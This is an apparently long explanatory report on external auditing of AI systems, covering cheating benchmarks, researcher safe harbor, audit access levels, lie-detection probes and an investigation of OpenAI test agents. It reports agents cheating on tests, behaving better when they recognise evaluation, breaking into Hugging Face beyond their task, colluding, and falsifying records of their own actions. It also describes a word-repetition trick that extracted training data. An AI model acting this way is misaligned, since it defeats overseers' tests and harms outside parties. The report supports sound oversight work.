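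Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan ran AI agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how its models will behave.

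The confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact place among the better models is uncertain, but it clearly cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash in these scenarios.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. That is sensible, but it means readers can't judge whether a scenario is fair, which is also true of tests that developers run on their own models. Gray Swan's tests have the advantage that one outside company applied them to many competing developers' models. But the company isn't entirely independent of those developers. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to developers. It is preparing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models are among those it tests.

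Cheating rates also depend heavily on the task. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts, compared with 3.4% in an earlier audit. For example, the models searched the internet for published solutions or read files that contained the answer. When Kouremetis told them not to cheat, with increasingly severe warnings, the overall rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. The study's 1,518 runs work out at one attempt per model, task and set of instructions, so the results for any single model rest on few runs.

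Results for an agent working alone may not apply to a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with more than 20,000 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too. A company planning to run hundreds of agents together should not assume that a low score on Gray Swan's test will hold.

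### Bans, lawsuits and other obstacles

Many developers' terms of service forbid users from getting around a model's safeguards, which people testing those safeguards have to do. A developer can enforce its terms by closing the tester's account. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, closed the account of the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its product could produce near-copies of frames from films. He opened new accounts to continue testing, and Midjourney closed those too.

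Testers also risk being sued, and even a lawsuit that fails takes up a small organisation's time and money. In the United States they have worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. A federal judge ruled in 2020 that researchers who break a website's terms to test for discrimination do not commit a crime under that law, but companies can still sue them for breach of contract. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over how it had collected data from X for an earlier study. The court dismissed the case, and an appeal was still pending when the Center published its count of Grok's images, according to Conger and colleagues.

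A legal right to data doesn't remove these obstacles if the company ignores that right. In June 2025 AlgorithmWatch, a watchdog group, asked X for data under the European Union's Digital Services Act to help it find accounts that promote "nudify" apps. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X refused with the same wording it had used to reject many other requests, and did not answer the group's complaint. Apple and Google, which had similar duties, made it fairly easy to get data from their app stores. Later, a few weeks before the Grok scandal, the European Commission fined X €120 million for offences that included withholding public data from researchers.

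Cost limits what testers can find. A test with 1,000 matched pairs takes 2,000 queries. Repeating it for ten properties on 20 models takes 400,000 queries, and the answers still have to be scored. That may be affordable when answers are short, but less so for agents, which can work on a single task for hours. University groups and charities therefore have to choose between testing many models roughly and testing a few well.

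Models also change or disappear. A tester who gets a different result a month later may not be able to tell whether the developer updated the model or the first result was a fluke. IBM has withdrawn its facial analysis service, so no one can repeat Gender Shades on it. Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to monitor systems continuously instead of relying on one test before release, but outsiders can do that only while the developer lets them use the system.

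### Safe harbor and shared reporting

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers give researchers a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish them for testing in good faith. Its legal part commits developers not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, such as reporting a serious flaw to the company before publishing it. Its technical part protects researchers' accounts, for example by letting universities vouch for the researchers or by giving anyone who loses an account a fair appeal.

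A developer might object that criminals would claim to be researchers. This worry is reasonable for the technical part, since a company often can't tell from the queries whether someone is testing a safeguard or trying to defeat it. The objection is weaker against the legal part, which would apply only to people who had followed the rules, and a court could check that afterwards. For accounts, an appeals process seems a fair compromise, because the company could still act quickly against someone it suspected.

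When Longpre and colleagues made the proposal, some companies already met part of it. Google, Anthropic and Meta protected people who reported conventional security faults, such as a way into another user's account, but this protection did not clearly cover someone testing a model for bias. After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI widened its policy to include research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed stress tests if researchers reported what they found, but made no explicit legal promise.

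Longpre and a larger group followed this in 2025 by proposing a standard form for reporting flaws, a programme at each company that accepts reports of all kinds of flaws, and a shared body to pass reports on to everyone affected. The shared body matters because developers use similar methods, so a trick that works on one model often works on others. In 2023, for example, researchers found that if they asked ChatGPT to repeat a word forever, it eventually produced passages of its training data, including people's contact details. Under the proposal, other developers would also hear of such a flaw and could check their own models for it.

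At present, many reports end up on public websites. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents described in places such as Hacker News and GitHub, two sites popular with programmers. Software sorted the reports and rated 121 of them severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many times the same agents worked without trouble. But testers can learn from them about failures they hadn't thought to look for.

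### What outside tests miss

A black-box test can show that a system treats two groups differently without showing why. Buolamwini and Gebru thought darker skin might not fully explain the difference they found, because it may go along with facial features or styles of dress that were rare in the training data. They couldn't check, because none of the three companies described its data. Finding the cause usually requires access to the data or the model.

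Rare behaviour is also hard to detect. If a tester sends 1,000 queries and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day could pass this test and still fail about 300,000 times a day.

Outsiders can't test models that a developer uses only internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, so testing OpenAI's public products would not have revealed what they were doing.

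The most troubling limit is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. The same model came first in Gray Swan's test of cheating, and a black-box tester cannot reliably tell how much of its 0.8% result is due to good behaviour and how much to recognising the test.

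Vadlamani and colleagues cite the precedent of Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road. The equivalent for AI systems is to study them in ordinary use, as the people who counted Grok's images did. But most conversations with AI systems are private, and the developer holds the records.

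## How much access an audit needs

An auditor who has the developer's cooperation can get past some of these limits. Different kinds of access let an auditor answer different questions, and an auditor can have all of one kind and none of another. It is therefore misleading to describe access on a single scale from black-box to "full", as people who negotiate audits often do.

### What each kind of access is for

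*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares black-box access with three alternatives. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and runs the system, such as training data, code and the results of internal tests. The table below adds the logs and staff interviews that Brundage and colleagues call for.

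| What the auditor gets | What she can do with it | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send inputs and compare the answers | Does the model recommend one group more often than another? |
| Output probabilities | See how likely the model was to answer differently | How close did it come to a dangerous answer? |
| Internal activity | Read or alter what the model computes on the way to an answer | Does it register that it is being tested? |
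| Weights | Search systematically for inputs that cause failures, or train the model further | Does it still have an ability that it refuses to use? |
| Training data and documents | Search the data, repeat the developer's tests | Had the model already seen the test questions? |
| Logs and staff | Compare the developer's account with its records | Did the developer leave out a test that went badly? |

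Seeing output probabilities can save an auditor many queries. Suppose the model that ranks job applications answers "recommend" for a certain CV 60% of the time. An auditor who sees only the answers needs about 1,000 queries to estimate this rate to within three percentage points. If she can see the probabilities, she can read the rate after one query, at least when the answer is a single word.

Internal activity can provide evidence that a problem is absent, which is hard to get from outputs. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. She can compare the answers it gives self-described liberals and conservatives, but only in the conversations she thinks to try. With internal access, she can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that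 information, though a better classifier might succeed. If hers succeeds, that shows only that the model represents the user's politics, which it could do without pandering.

Access to the weights lets an auditor look for abilities that safety training has suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers almost entirely undid a model's safety measures by training it on a few harmful examples. By doing the same, an auditor can learn what someone who stole the weights could do with the model.

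She learns nothing from this about how the developer made the model. Conversely, a regulator could have every document about a model but no way to run it.

### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that an audit based only on outputs can't be rigorous. The results depend on which inputs the auditor picks, and a developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

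A black-box auditor also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, she can't tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked its answer. The difference matters because a filter offers no protection once someone has stolen the model. Asking the chatbot for its reasons doesn't help much, since models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

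White-box access also makes it easier to find failures. For a model that classifies images, an auditor with this access can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the result, and then change all the pixels in the direction that causes a mistake. A black-box auditor has to find such changes largely by trial and error. She can sometimes reuse attacks developed on open models, which have also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, but only for weaknesses the models share.

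These are good reasons to expect deeper access to improve audits, but Casper and colleagues reviewed other people's research and did not measure how large the improvement would be. Three of the team worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models and would benefit from deeper access.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, emphasise the strengths of black-box access more. They call it the necessary minimum for an audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system being audited and works whatever the system's design. A necessary minimum may still not be enough. But they go too far in saying that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently behaved better when it recognised a test, and a developer could also give the auditor answers from a different model.

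The usual objection to deeper access is that secrets will leak. Casper and colleagues reply that a developer can let auditors run any analysis on its servers without letting them copy the weights, or can have them work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. They add that developers already run a similar risk with their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

### Searching for a hidden objective

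Researchers can test how much access helps an audit by hiding something in a model and seeing which auditors find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a test, called an "auditing game". They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model.

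*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model did not. This fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but four teams and one model are not much evidence. The teams may also have differed in skill, and the result doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference.

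Human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in copies of a Llama model. They trained each behaviour in four ways, producing 56 models. The agent, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each one and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

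The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. None of the tools for inspecting the model's internals did as well. One of them, which altered the model's activity to make it more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3% because the altered model often confessed to faults it didn't have. For the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

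This weakens the case for white-box access less than it seems to. The agent often used its tools badly. When one tool turned up signs of programming competitions in a model that cheated on coding tests, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A better auditor might have followed the clue. The agent also had no access to the training data, unlike the successful team in the game that Goyal and colleagues describe. And the best "black-box" tool had to query the model in a way that chatbots don't normally offer the public.

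Black-box audits depend on how much a model reveals in its written reasoning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to identify biases planted in models. The agent's success with black-box tools correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model mentioned its bias while reasoning. If newer models do more reasoning without writing it down, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra, auditors who see only text will probably miss more.

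### Varying access, queries and computing power together

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, Goyal and colleagues varied the auditor's access, number of queries, and computing power to see whether more of one could make up for less of another. Most of this debate treats access as the only constraint on an auditor.

They used the same method for three audit tasks:

1. Take a set of models for which the correct answer to the audit question is known.
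2. Train a small neural network, called a probe, to work out that answer from whatever the auditor can see.
3. Repeat this for every combination of access, queries and computing power. Access starts with the model's answers, then adds probabilities or raw scores, then one internal layer after another, starting from the output end. Computing power means the size of the probe.
4. Find the combinations that give equally good audits. If a combination with less access and more queries does as well as one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor can trade one for the other.

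Goyal and colleagues ran each combination 64 times, to separate its effect from chance.

#### Measuring a fairness gap

The fairness gap is the absolute difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

A hiring model that selects 30% of one group and 20% of the other has a gap of 0.10, even if it makes no errors.

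Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes, penalizing some for having a gap and rewarding others. The probe estimated a classifier's gap from between 4 and 100 queries to it, half from each group.

Going from 4 to 100 queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 with all but the smallest probes. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but internal access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined entirely by the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough of them has little reason to examine the model's internals.

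The result for computing power is less convincing. With 100 queries, the probe had to take in 5,450 numbers at once, and the smallest probes had only one neuron in each layer to process them. Their poor performance may be due more to the probe's design than to the computing power a fairness audit needs. An auditor could also average the answers for each group, which takes almost no computing power.

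#### Detecting misreported answers

In the second task, the auditor sends a query and a dishonest developer returns the model's answer to a different input, for example to hide discrimination. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. They chose each substitute input so that the model gave the opposite answer with similar confidence, which made the deception hard to spot.

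The probe's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. When the probe received only the model's yes-or-no answers, it scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a "yes" by itself contains no sign of which input produced it.

Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the final answer.

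The audit didn't work without internal access. With it, the average score rose to only about 0.69, which is far from reliable detection. That average includes probes trained on very few queries.

The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In an earlier version of the experiment, Goyal and colleagues did not match the substitute's confidence to the original's, and the raw score alone was enough to detect the substitute almost perfectly. A more determined developer could fake the internal activity too, though faking several layers consistently is harder than changing one answer. If the auditor had the weights and ran the model herself, the developer would have no chance to substitute anything, but she would still have to check that these were the weights of the model the developer sells.

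#### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four real language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, made by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The models judged whether simple statements were true, such as "Bishkek is a city." In some conversations, they had hidden instructions to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model followed those instructions and gave a wrong answer to a question it could otherwise answer correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

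The table gives the average scores across the four models, using the largest probe. As before, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the probe could see | 100 conversations | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.727 | 0.810 | 0.871 | 0.904 |
| The above and one internal layer | 0.924 | 0.953 | 0.974 | 0.981 |
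| The above and all six layers tested | 0.941 | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.993 |

Auditors could make up for some missing access with more data. A probe given only text from 3,000 conversations did slightly worse than one given word probabilities from 1,000. A probe given one internal layer and 1,000 conversations did about as well as one given six layers and 300 conversations.

Text and probabilities from 3,000 conversations were less useful to the auditor than one internal layer from 100. More varied data might have closed the gap, since the largest data sets mostly added more conversations about the same statements. The first internal layer helped a lot and the other five added very little, so a developer that provided one layer would have given this auditor most of what she needed. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

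The benefit of full access varies between models, which the averages hide. With a smaller probe and 3,000 conversations, full access added 0.21 to the score for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's, because lies by Google's model were easier to spot from the text. A rule based on one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

The most important result for real audits is that the probes did badly on lies they had not been trained to detect. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, the user said they wanted to build a weapon, and the model lied by choosing the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The probes detected this lie no better than chance in the Llama and Mistral models. More training data often made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies, and so did more access for some kinds.

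Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have partly learned to recognise a model that has been told to lie. Auditors worry most about lies that nobody asked for, and they have no labelled examples of those to train probes on.

### From 865 parameters to a frontier company

Each classifier in the first two tasks has 865 parameters and takes in five numbers about an imaginary person. The largest probe in the fairness task had about 200,000 parameters, making it more than 200 times the size of the model it audited. A probe used to audit a frontier model will be much smaller than the model. The probes in these tasks also learned from more than a thousand similar models, each with a known answer, which an auditor of a frontier model won't have.

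The finding about fairness probably carries over anyway, because the gap is defined by selection rates, which depend only on the model's outputs. The hard part of a real audit would be finding applications that resemble the ones employers receive. The finding about misreporting also rests partly on logic, since an auditor can't tell where a bare "yes" came from, whatever the model's size. But nobody should expect the gain from a particular layer to be the same in a larger model.

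The lie-detection results come from models of a realistic size, but they also varied the most across models and kinds of lies. They support the claim that internal access can help a lot, but they don't establish how much access a regulator should require.

The experiments also leave out much of what an auditor of a company would want, including training data, documents, staff, and what she could learn by retraining the model. The size of a probe is also a narrow measure of computing power, because an auditor of AI agents would use much of her computing power to run the agents. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their three tasks don't represent all audits, and offer the method for others to extend. At this stage, the method is mainly useful for showing that the access an audit needs depends on the task.

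### Information and time

Tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, have their own access requirements. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more exact vocabulary that distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time for testing.

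They combine these into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training or filters; written reasoning | Outline of training topics, the instructions the model runs under, details of safeguards | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Also output probabilities and further training on the evaluator's own data | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 working days |
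| AL3 | Also internal activity and more flexible retraining | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 working days |

Even AL1 gives evaluators much more access than the public gets. They need a version of the model without safety training because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 would suit a minor update and AL2 a much more capable model. They think developers could provide AL2 now. AL3 is more experimental, and as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

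Auditors also need enough time, without which other kinds of access can be useless. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no more than a week. That is enough to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or find out why one failed. Hundreds of pages of internal reports would not have helped much, because the evaluators would have had no time to read them. A longer period can delay a release, however, and the developer may change the model while the evaluators are still testing it.

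Charnock and colleagues say that different aspects of access don't seem to be substitutes, but they also accept that deeper access can partly make up for a shorter test, so they disagree with Goyal and colleagues less than they appear to. How much one kind of access can make up for another depends on what the auditor is looking for. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it sees a particular sequence of three words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are a trillion such sequences, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 32 years. More queries are a poor substitute for internal access in that case, although they work well for measuring a fairness gap.

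These levels are judgements based on public information and one reading of the EU code. They describe the access evaluators could receive. Charnock and colleagues did not test how many additional dangerous abilities evaluators would find at each level.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues start from a different question, which is how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Their *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

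| Level | What auditors examine | Main access | What the conclusion is worth | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, usually for a few weeks | Queries to several versions, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents | Rules out obvious problems, but takes the company's statements largely on trust | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices, for months | Some internal access, samples of logs and training data, interviews across departments | Can catch negligence and selective reporting, but assumes the company isn't actively deceiving the auditors | $1 million or more |
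| AAL-3, high | All the company's activities, for years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | Can catch most concealment, but not the most sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus the computing hardware, continuously | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Should hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

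A high level means that the auditors have good grounds for their conclusion, which could be that the company's safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable straight away, and thought AAL-4 might be possible by late 2027 if work on the technology began soon. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

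The levels are based on the good observation that an audit can mislead people when the auditor is right about the system she examined but wrong about the company. She may have tested the company's best-behaved product, or tested a product before the developer relaxed a filter. Or the greatest risk may come from systems the company runs only internally, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

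A single level still combines things that an auditor may need separately. An auditor investigating whether managers overrode the safety team before a release needs records and interviews but no access to the model's internals. An auditor measuring a fairness gap might need only AAL-1 and many queries, plus one element of AAL-2, a check that the model she tested is the one customers use.

The labels aren't consistent either. Brundage and colleagues call the model access at AAL-1 black-box, although it includes the raw scores from which a model calculates its output probabilities. Charnock and colleagues classify access to those scores as grey-box. A reader told that an auditor had "black-box access" therefore can't tell whether the auditor saw the scores. Casper and colleagues sensibly want every audit report to state what access the auditors had and what methods they used.

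### Why "full access" is the wrong unit

A law that gave auditors "full access" would be too vague to enforce, and it would require developers to reveal secrets that many audits don't need. It might also leave out what matters most, because a developer could hand over every weight but allow only five days for the audit, or too few queries to measure anything. It makes more sense to start with the question the audit is meant to answer, and then specify the access, queries, computing power, documents and time needed to answer it.

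Auditors don't always know in advance what they need to ask. The teams in the auditing game were looking for an objective that nobody had described to them, and a company with something to hide would prefer a narrow list of questions. Auditors therefore need the right to request more access when they find something suspicious. Developers will sometimes have good reasons to refuse, so Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation to settle disputes quickly. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses without adequate justification, as financial auditors can.

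## The terms on which outside evaluators are let in

An auditor who knows what access she needs may still not get it, because few laws oblige a developer to grant it. The two sides have to negotiate what she will see, who will pay her and what she can publish. The most detailed public record of such an agreement comes from the investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

### The Hugging Face investigation

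During OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents began communicating with one another, although the company had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

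OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice in August, after their drafts raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. They spent six days on site in total. They took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the material.

The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
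3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the behaviour?

METR had already published close equivalents of the first six as suggestions for any investigation of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh and set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July.

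The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not query the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said that it had shut the model down and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

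OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms.

### What the investigators established

The investigation added a detailed account of the agents' reasoning and cooperation to what OpenAI had already announced. Many of the agents had tasks that a fault in the test made impossible, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. That search led to the attack on Hugging Face. Judging by what the agents wrote, they wanted to find clues about how the automatic scoring worked more than to steal the answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in regardless. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified part of the record of their own actions, though only in small experiments as far as the investigators could tell.

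These details affect what OpenAI needs to fix. Better security would help contain agents like these, but it wouldn't make them less willing to cooperate in deceiving a scorer.

The investigators also checked how complete their data was, which outsiders can rarely do. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. That selection could leave out agents that had helped with the planning but not the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search, for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators then took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the margin of error on that figure is about six percentage points.

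The check is limited because OpenAI also supplied the copy of the message board. The agents communicated in other places too, though Wijk and colleagues thought only a small share of the relevant messages appeared there.

One weakness of the investigation was that it depended on OpenAI's own technology. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the incident. They made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators acknowledge that they could not rule out deliberate deception by the model. Using another company's model would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential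 transcripts outside its control or bring a competitor's model onto its premises.

### What they could not examine

The agreed dates excluded some of the most important events. In a presentation at Black Hat, a security conference, OpenAI said that agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that agents had kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, and 13 July because that was the date of the last serious attack on Hugging Face. Those dates are reasonable for studying one attack, but much less suitable for finding out whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings.

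The two sides also ruled out questions about OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage to security, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. The investigators did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how it had arisen in training. Their report therefore explains what the agents did much better than what the company did, although accountability, in Bovens's sense, depends mainly on the company's conduct.

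OpenAI published its own report, which drew partly on the investigation. The investigators did not see the report before publication or check its claims, so their work doesn't confirm it.

### How the redaction statement worked

The investigators open their report by stating that, except where they note otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." This statement gave them some protection against the company's right to remove material.

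When OpenAI removed something, the investigators tried to agree with the company on wording that would tell readers what kind of information was missing. If the two sides could not agree and the material was important, the investigators could say so in the statement at the top. This made it hard for OpenAI to hide that important information had been removed.

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. According to a note elsewhere, OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

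The statement covers only what mattered to the investigators' conclusions on seven agreed questions. OpenAI could have removed something irrelevant to all seven but of great interest to a regulator, and the statement would still have been true. Readers also have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

OpenAI commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They acknowledge in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. These considerations influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but it also shows how a company can influence a report without demanding changes.

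### Invited guests and accident investigators

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI let them in without being legally required to, while its own staff were still working out what had happened, and gave them more data when they found gaps. They published their report four weeks after the two sides reached agreement, whereas official accident investigations often take more than a year.

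Some critics want outside evaluators to have much stronger powers, like those of air-accident investigators. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board decides what to investigate without needing an airline's invitation, and it can inspect the wreckage and compel people to produce records and testify. The airline and the manufacturer usually contribute expertise, but the Board writes the report. It can also release a trade secret, after giving notice, if necessary to protect health and safety. Taxpayers pay for its work. The Board can't punish anyone, so its influence depends on how thorough and credible its findings are.

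With those powers, investigators of the Hugging Face breach could have examined events as far back as May and asked which managers knew about the message boards. They would also have had less reason to worry about whether they would be invited back.

Inviting outside evaluators to examine an incident is also no use if nobody notices it. Fortune (2026) reports that after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its records and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, which nobody had detected at the time.

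The investigators were right to accept OpenAI's terms, because the realistic alternative in July was probably no outside investigation. But the terms would be a poor model for a permanent system, because a company with more to hide could allow narrower questions and share fewer transcripts, and still call the investigation independent.

### From visitors to embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access close to that of its staff, whereas investigators who arrive after a breach have to reconstruct it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Testing a model alone also doesn't show whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs, or how staff respond to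 a warning. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator itself, but it is right about the timing, since OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved in the breach.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in September 2026 to embedded evaluators. They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about each model, but Amodei admitted there that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) treated that line as a concession that a long report may be incomplete. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly made a similar pledge.

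Within a week, more than 100 experts had signed a letter setting conditions for the arrangement. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, backed the letter. The signatories wanted full access, according to the headline, but evaluators and companies would still have to define that term.

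*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings don't influence decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer and report publicly. This would make it harder for a company to cite the evaluators' presence as evidence of safety, since readers could see which claims the evaluators had checked.

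### The dispute over publication

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

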